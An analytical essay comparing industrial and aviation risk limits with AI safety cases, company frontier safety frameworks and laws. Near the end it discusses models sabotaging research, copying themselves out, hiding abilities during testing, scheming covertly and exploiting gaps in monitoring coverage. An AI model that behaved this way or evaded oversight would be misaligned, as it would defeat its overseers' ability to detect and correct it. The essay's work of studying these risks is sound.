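For most industrial risks in Britain, the operator has duties beyond meeting a numerical limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out three regions of risk. A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

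HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explains how inspectors applied this test to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. An operator had to adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years. At the guidance's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is £330,000. For sites close to the unacceptable region of risk, the guidance mentions a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit, so the operator might have to spend up to £3.3 million.

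The number of people who could die at once also affects this judgement. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites legal guidance that decisions about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An operator may therefore have to spend more per expected death averted to prevent one large accident than to prevent several small ones.

### Curves of frequency against deaths

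Regulators often compare small accidents with large ones using an FN curve, which plots how frequently accidents kill N or more people against N. They can then draw a limit on the chart, called a criterion line, and check whether a site's curve stays below it.

HSE's published limit treats the risk from one major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from studies of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable. In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE extended this single point to accidents of other sizes by assuming a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer.

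The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites has a slope of −2, so accidents with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Dutch authorities have used it as a guide value and could approve a site above the line if they justified the decision.

| Accidents that kill at least | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 people | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
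| 1,000 people | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

Frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on the British line, so that line includes no extra aversion to large accidents, while the Dutch line does. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, notes that a steep line favours designs with less potential for large accidents, and that limits vary widely between regulators. Even within Britain, ONR's upper limit for accidents with 100 deaths is ten times stricter than the line derived from HSE's criterion.

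Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable decisions, because a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is otherwise. For example, a site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years would fail the British test, with 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second site has accidents that kill 10 people once in 1,250 years, 100 people once in 12,500 years and 1,000 people once in 125,000 years. It would pass because its curve stays below the line everywhere, even though it causes almost twice as many expected deaths and could kill twenty times as many people at once.

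As with AI releases, the risks from separate sites add up. A country with 1,000 sites that only just met HSE's criterion could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years.

Others object to the extra aversion itself. In its guidance on chemical sites, HSE reports that research had questioned building this aversion into a formula, and tells inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths instead. The two risks in the opening example are equally bad by that measure.

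HSE acknowledged the drawbacks of FN curves but found them helpful "in the absence of much else". Evans and Verlander's criticism applies more strongly to the pass-or-fail line than to the curve. A regulator can plot the curve to see where the danger lies, then judge the site by its total expected harm, giving large accidents extra weight if society wants that. The weight would at least be explicit, and one bad point on the curve could not decide the result.

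### Applying these limits to AI

Engineers in these industries have failure records, which AI developers lack for catastrophes. The FAA can use component failure rates and decades of service data from similar aircraft. But it considers the data so imprecise that a design may comply even if its calculated probability of catastrophic failure is up to three times the limit.

Aircraft and reactor designs also change slowly, and operators must assess important modifications. AI developers release new models within months of the last ones, and a user can give an existing model new abilities by connecting it to other software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes quickly. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and methods for anticipating misuse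 are still immature.

Accidents in these industries can also kill only a limited number of people. A plane crash kills at most the people aboard and some on the ground. HSE cautions that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. If extended to the death of all 8 billion people alive, the British line would allow one such event in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line one in about 6 × 10²² years. No evidence could support either figure, and neither regulator designed its line for human extinction.

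The existing limits are more useful as ceilings. ONR considers a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 of killing 100 people unacceptable for a nuclear site, so anyone who would accept a higher risk of human extinction from an AI system should explain why. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people, so by the break-even rule, AI's benefits would have to be larger than a nuclear site's by a similar factor to justify even the same probability.

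The units of a borrowed limit matter because a tiny hourly risk adds up over time and across systems. At one in a billion per hour, an AI system that runs all year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year. With 1,000 such systems whose failures were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 115.

Some of aviation's other rules don't require a reliable probability. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. A regulator could likewise require specific safeguards for an AI model whose failure could be catastrophic, even if nobody could estimate how likely that failure was.

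A developer might use three AI monitors to watch a model for dangerous behaviour. Under the FAA's rule against single failures, they would count as three safeguards only if the developer could show that they would not fail together. The correlated errors among language models suggest that showing this would be hard even if the monitors came from different companies.

Regulators could also require more independent checking for more dangerous models, as DO-178C does for more critical software. But aviation engineers can trace each part of a program to a written requirement, whereas a neural network learns most of its behaviour during training. More checks would justify more confidence only if they could reveal the dangerous behaviour.

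## How confidence is assessed in safety cases

A regulator who asks for more checks also needs a way to judge how much confidence they justify together. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument provides. They used part of a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

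### From the top claim to the evidence

The template divides its top claim in two: the model would not help attackers carry out familiar kinds of cyberattack, and it poses no risk of new kinds. Because nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer argues that a new kind of attack would do limited damage because the model would be offline within seven days. This argument assumes that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, that the developer updates the safety case within another five days, and that it shuts the model down within one more.

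The seven-day limit doesn't follow from these sub-claims alone, since the company might lose time between the steps. The argument therefore includes a side-claim that each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. Each sub-claim also needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill, and the side-claim is that the drill resembled a real emergency.

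The developer must also show that seven days is short enough. In Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer argues that no new kind of attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, so an AI-assisted one would not either. The historical claim would be hard to defend, since a White House assessment put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware at $10 billion. The argument also works only for harm that a company can stop by withdrawing the model, so it could not justify publishing a model's weights.

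A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. It may be evidence that a claim is false, such as past attacks that went unnoticed for weeks. It may cast doubt on the evidence, for example if testers chose tasks that hid the model's abilities. Or it may be a reason the claim could be false even though the evidence is good. For example, a drill may have gone perfectly, but managers under pressure to keep a profitable model online might ignore the protocol in a real incident.

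### Assurance 2.0

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a method called Assurance 2.0, which Barrett and colleagues followed. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each conclusion follows from the claims supporting it and that the evidence is strong enough to accept. They judge evidence partly by how much it changes their beliefs. If an assessor was 95% sure of a claim before a test and 96% sure afterwards, the test contributed little, even though the final figure is high.

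The next step is to search for defeaters. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept a residual risk. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join the search, because developers are motivated to conclude that their own system is safe. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecutor's bias offsets the defence lawyer's. An external review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

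Someone must then decide whether the residual risks are acceptable, given how likely and how severe the harm would be. Barrett and colleagues found this hard for new kinds of attack. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee those attacks, but judging the risk that monitoring misses one requires some idea of what the attack would do.

A sound argument may still deserve little confidence. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of 100 steps and the doubts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one step is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have assessors consider the probability of the top claim separately, and only after they have found the argument sound.

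### Combining seven components

The seven-day argument has seven components: three judgements about how well the evidence supports a sub-claim, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the company loses no time between steps. Barrett and colleagues gave them hypothetical probabilities.

| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
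| Safety case updated within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They were 80% confident that there would be no delay between steps. The product method multiplies everything together:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

This gives 17% confidence in the seven-day limit, if the seven components are independent.

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is false. If the doubts are d₁ to d₇, then

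confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇)

In the example, the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method cannot guarantee any confidence. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the method's assumptions, but the bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent.

They then asked how sure an assessor would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall, if all seven had the same probability p. The two methods give

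1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.29%

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.27%

Either way, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, which allows roughly a 1 in 140 chance of error. For an overall target of 99.99%, both methods require about 99.9986% confidence in each component, or a 1 in 70,000 chance of error. Arguments with more components require even higher confidence in each one.

| Components | Doubt allowed in each for 95% overall | For 99.99% overall |
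|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 million |

A 99.99% target isn't excessive for a one-time catastrophe, since by the conservative bound the risk could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. But one of the seven components concerns whether executives would take a product offline within a day, and no company has made enough such decisions to support a 1 in 70,000 chance of error.

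Both methods can make an argument look weaker than it is. They treat every component as necessary, but if detection took two days and the developer updated the safety case in three, it would still meet the seven-day limit. They can also understate confidence when doubts overlap. Monitoring, updating and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget, so if one is inadequate, the others probably are too. With 99.29% confidence in each component, overall confidence is 95.1% if the doubts are independent and 99.29% if they always coincide.

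A developer who replaces one vague claim with ten explicit ones may get a lower confidence figure than a developer who leaves the doubts hidden. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure to account for a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues consider this adjustment ad hoc and subjective.

The calculation is more useful for deciding which doubts to investigate. In the example, refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, and overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Refuting the doubt about managers ignoring the shutdown protocol would raise overall confidence only to 20%.

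### Language models as a panel of experts

Assessors can estimate the individual probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed least.

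The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its instances disagreed more, although this pattern fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

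Good calibration on 100 questions is weak support for using the panel in a safety case. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event the same middling probability, but a safety case needs extreme probabilities, and the panel's were less extreme than the human ones. By the rule of three, an assessor would need about 420 judgements without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that such judgements are wrong no more than 1 time in 140, and about 210,000 to show that they are wrong no more than 1 time in 70,000.

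The researchers also asked the panel about eight defeaters in the original template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave a 19% probability to the eighth, that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

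An auditor could therefore rerun the panel and get much the same answer, which is harder with human experts. But each run could repeat the same error, because all 50 "experts" were the same model, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model share nearly all their errors on estimation questions. A more capable model would probably forecast better, but its copies would still share its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, alone or with help from language models.

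### Independent lines of argument

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence than one. Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, and either would be enough to establish the claim if sound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, so confidence in the claim is at least 99.75%. With three such arguments, confidence would be at least 99.9875%, and with four it would exceed 99.99%.

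But the arguments may share an assumption, for example that the model did not hide its abilities during testing. Suppose this assumption has a 2% chance of being false, and each argument still has a 5% chance of failing overall. Two arguments then give only 97.9% confidence, and adding more arguments cannot raise it above 98%. Compared with independent doubts, shared doubts therefore raise overall confidence when every component is necessary, because the doubts overlap, and lower it when any one argument would be enough.

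The same reasoning applies to evidence. If E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence for a claim C, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is also true. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure, after one test, that a model cannot write dangerous malware. The model then takes a second test, based on a different method, that 95% of harmless models would pass but only 10% of dangerous ones would. A pass raises confidence to 97%. If the second test instead resembled the first so closely that 90% of the dangerous models that passed the first would also pass the second, a pass would raise confidence only to 81%.

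Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a separately developed backup makes a system more reliable, but they think it is very hard to show by how much. For frequent, minor failures, developers can eventually measure the improvement from the operating record, but they have to demonstrate a backup's value in advance if they rely on it to prevent a one-time catastrophe.

### The dispute over numbers

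A regulator who follows the break-even rule needs a probability that the safety claim is true. Barrett and colleagues hoped that this probability would also help developers decide when they had done enough safety work. Safety engineers are mostly sceptical. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for a 2024 study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single number. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed the methods then available and found that some could produce implausible results. Supporters had mostly illustrated their methods with examples, without testing whether the methods worked.

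Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle position. They accept that confidence can be a subjective probability. They also hold that the confidence required differs by orders of magnitude between everyday systems and those that could do great harm, and that developers can't reach the higher levels just by putting more effort into everyday methods. But according to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby place little weight on the absolute figures that Assurance 2.0 produces, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument, mainly for less critical systems. The method is therefore least suited to catastrophic risks, for which a regulator most needs a reliable figure.

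After their own attempt, Barrett and colleagues largely agreed. They think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them. They would show executives the quality of the evidence and the argument, and how much outside reviewers agree, alongside any numerical confidence. Another option is to put the probability inside the claim, for example by arguing that the chance of a certain level of harm is below 1%. The developer must then defend that figure with evidence about the system, instead of applying a general formula to the finished argument.

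The ACARP principle, that one should be as confident as reasonably practicable, is a standard with no numerical threshold. By analogy with ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a developer would keep improving the evidence until the cost of doing so was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But British regulators combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk, and ACARP would need a similar lower limit on confidence. Without one, a developer could do everything practicable, remain only 70% confident that a model won't cause a catastrophe, and still comply.

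Rough numbers can justify a refusal more easily than an approval. If generous estimates for every component give only 80% confidence, a regulator who requires 99.99% should refuse, even if the 80% is off by several percentage points. A calculated 99.99% is a much weaker basis for approval, because a single overlooked doubt of 1% would lower it to about 99%.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers build safety cases. They consider confidence assessment a characteristic feature of safety cases, but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" while neglecting many of the established methods. Aerospace engineers base their confidence on decisions made throughout a system's design, and testing is only part of their evidence. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue, after training a model, that testers found nothing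 dangerous. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, change how they train a model in response, and maintain the safety case until they retire the model. They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues' expanded version partly fills this gap.

In 2025, Habli and other researchers at the University of York proposed a broader approach called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Their safety case would cover the whole system in its social setting, consider safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, and follow established safety practice, including the principle that effort should be proportionate to risk. That principle supports requiring stronger evidence of safety when a catastrophe is possible, but someone still has to decide how much stronger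 the evidence should be.

Better design records would help, but developers still know too little about how their models work. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Accidents have come from flawed requirements, as with the 737 MAX. AI developers face both problems, because they don't know every setting in which people will use a model and can't trace its behaviour to a specification. They have to rely on methods such as random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby think justify very little confidence.

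### Practice at OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to models that are still in training. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

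*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how the reviews should work. After the training team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently, and the training team must respond. This resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and the company must have a plan to pause training at once if a new problem might invalidate the case.

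The news report mentions no required confidence level, but it is a summary and could have left one out. If the company sets none, each reviewer has to decide how much confidence to require, and the strictest reviewer determines the standard. Because all three reviewers read the same case and rely on the same tests, they may all miss the same flaw.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards at three stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment during external deployment. Evidence from each stage can help the company decide whether to move a model to the next. This evidence helps most with failures frequent enough for staff to notice before the public is exposed. If a model could cause a catastrophe during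 research or internal use, the developer needs high confidence in its safety before those stages begin.

The quality of the evidence also depends on how the company works. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October essay in *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that leading AI labs need the rigour of nuclear plants, and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, haste is a reason to doubt every part of a safety case, and more arguments from the same hurried teams would do little to reduce that doubt.

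## Thresholds and margins in company frameworks and laws

AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks of their models, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York now require them. Most of these frameworks and laws build in caution through safety margins and the burden of proof. Few contain any probability, and none gives a figure for how much confidence a safety case needs.

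### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers amended the act to follow California's wording.

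The words "single incident" exclude most diversifiable risks. A model that caused 10,000 deaths in 10,000 unrelated conversations would pose no catastrophic risk under this definition, while one that helped a terrorist kill 51 people could. It is less clear whether a faulty update that killed 60 people in 60 cities on the same day would count as a single incident.

Companies set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic covers California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or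 $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A confidence level means little without one of these definitions, because a developer could be 99% confident that a model won't threaten human survival but much less confident that it won't help someone kill 51 people.

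### The European safety margin

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against general-purpose models since August 2026. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a developer to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

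Measure 4.1 of the code requires this margin to account for three sources of uncertainty. The danger may grow after the assessment, for instance because people find ways to make the model more capable. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The safeguards may work less well than expected if somebody gets around them or switches them off. For errors in the assessment, the code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been, the kind of record that justifies a weather forecaster's confidence.

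The code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million per year. It is 95% confident in each of three limits: later improvements will at most double this figure, testing errors have made it at most three times too low, and failed safeguards will raise it at most fivefold. Multiplying the three factors gives a margin of 30, so the developer would claim a chance of about 1 in 33,000 per year instead of 1 in a million.

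If the three errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centred on no error, a margin of 30 is larger than necessary. The logarithms of 2, 3 and 5 then combine like the sides of a right-angled box:

√[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 2.07

The margin for 95% confidence is e^2.07, or about 8. But a model that hid its abilities during testing might also evade monitoring, so one cause could make both the assessment and the safeguards fail. If all three errors always moved together, the developer would need the full margin of 30.

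| Confidence in the claim | Margin if errors are independent | Margin if errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 49 | about 600 |

A developer could call any of these margins appropriate. Samwald and colleagues also let developers describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", which can't be multiplied by a numerical margin such as 8. Developers must explain their margins to the European AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. Officials can then compare companies and ask why one left a larger margin than another, but the code doesn't specify which answers they should accept.

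### When a company cannot rule out a danger

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. For example, a model reaches the third tier for cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

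This practice puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. If evaluators are 70% sure that a model is below the threshold, a company that needs to rule out the danger can't treat it as below, though a company acting on its best guess would. But OpenAI doesn't define "rule out", so a manager could reasonably accept 90% confidence or insist on 99.9%. The framework also presents the practice as an example of past caution, which leaves OpenAI free to choose differently next time.

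OpenAI sensibly treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get better performance from it. More testing of the same kind therefore can't establish how capable the model might become. This problem is worse at the highest tier for loss of control, which describes a model so stealthy that monitoring its reasoning could not reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Once a model might be that stealthy, the absence of warning signs would be weak evidence that it was below the tier.

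Confidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold also does not translate directly into confidence about harm. Once a model crosses one, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and judges whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The framework sets no numerical limit on that risk, so two reviewers could agree about what the model can do and still disagree about whether to release it.

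### Anthropic's retreat from unilateral limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, released in February 2026, no longer makes this commitment unconditionally. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all developers, and that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

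In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. The request applies to four kinds of model: one that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, one that can replace rare experts in developing new weapons, one with the access and skill to sabotage important institutions, and one that automates research in fields such as AI. Anthropic expects the early arguments about sabotage to be fairly simple and to rely mainly on what models cannot do. By the time AI automates AI research, the analysis should meet "very high evidentiary standards", partly because the models may have produced or manipulated much of the evidence.

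An earlier version of the policy required evaluators to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That may be an honest assessment, but uncertainty about the right margin is also a reason to want a larger one.

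### Marginal risk

Anthropic still promises to publish the absolute risk from its models. If it considers the industry's total risk high but continues partly because others would pose similar dangers anyway, it must also compare itself with competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must then approve the report. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses the lead.

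How much this comparison lowers a model's risk depends on the type of harm. A terrorist who can already get the same help from another company's model gains little from a new one, so the marginal risk may be close to zero. A model that might escape on its own is different. Suppose existing models have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new model adds an independent 2% chance. The total becomes

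1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%

The new model has added 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as if no other dangerous model existed.

Anthropic has a better case for continuing if stopping would make another developer more dangerous. If a rival with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe would take its place, the total risk would be 13.6% after a pause and 11.8% without one. Anthropic would have to show that the rival would take its place and that its own 2% figure is more trustworthy than the rival's. Every developer has an incentive to believe both claims about itself, and if all of them accept this reasoning, none will stop, however high the total risk becomes.

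Other companies have made similar allowances. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed, says so publicly and concludes that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, required the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the danger. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model could fall outside Meta's highest risk category if other tools were equally dangerous.

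### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of it and seems likely to cause further acceleration. The company revised the wording in July 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Under the current text, Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects.

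A month later, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to that version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

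METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's capabilities were advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's measure differs somewhat from Anthropic's, but the range shows how much a decision about a doubling threshold depends on the burden of proof. A company that treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules this out would conclude that it had been crossed. A company that waits for strong evidence of a doubling would conclude that it had not, because the range includes 1.3. A company that goes by its best estimate might change its conclusion after a small revision, because the estimate is so close to the threshold.

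Readers can't easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders' confidence in the estimate therefore depends heavily on their trust in METR's judgement, and METR reports significant uncertainty about how to combine the evidence.

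In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

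Acting on an expectation makes sense if the danger could arrive faster than a company can respond. In the policy's illustration, a normal year of progress multiplies effective compute by 9, and a year at double speed multiplies it by 9², or 81. The most acute fear described in the August report was a year in which effective compute grew between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. A thousand is about 9^3.1, so the feared range begins at roughly three times normal speed. METR's range extends almost to that speed. The two scales aren't identical, but the gap between the warning level and the feared range looks no larger than the uncertainty about where Anthropic stands.

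Meeting the threshold triggers planned security and monitoring measures but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It also triggers external review if the company redacts a risk report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions.

### How Anthropic rates misalignment

The August report also rates the risk that a model will deliberately do serious harm from inside an organisation, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic considers eight such pathways. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent, and breaks it into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind,

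risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share left unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and widespread | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

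Anthropic also argues that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger and that deliberate tampering with a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The equation is sound, but its parts are not independent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz objects that if widespread misalignment exists, Anthropic has by definition failed to detect it, so its safeguards probably work worse than it thinks. Much of Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that current models are bad at scheming without leaving evidence, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

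Some invented numbers show how much that could matter. If severe, widespread misalignment has a 1 in 100 chance and safeguards would miss it 1 time in 10, the risk of unprevented misalignment is 1 in 1,000. Now allow a 5% chance that models can scheme covertly, and suppose that this would raise the two figures to 1 in 5 and 9 in 10. The total is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

The risk has risen tenfold, nearly all of it from doubt about one claim.

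The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible ones, Anthropic argues that a model would need many harmful attempts, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff could then intervene. One of its monitors examines a quarter of certain potentially consequential actions. If each of ten attempts had an independent 1 in 4 chance of detection, monitoring would catch at least one 94% of the time, but it would catch a single decisive attempt only 25% of the time. Other monitors add coverage, but Mowshowitz reports that a second filter, meant to remove false alarms, discarded most of the true alarms in two cases. Anthropic also admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, in which case its attempts would not fall randomly between monitored and unmonitored actions.

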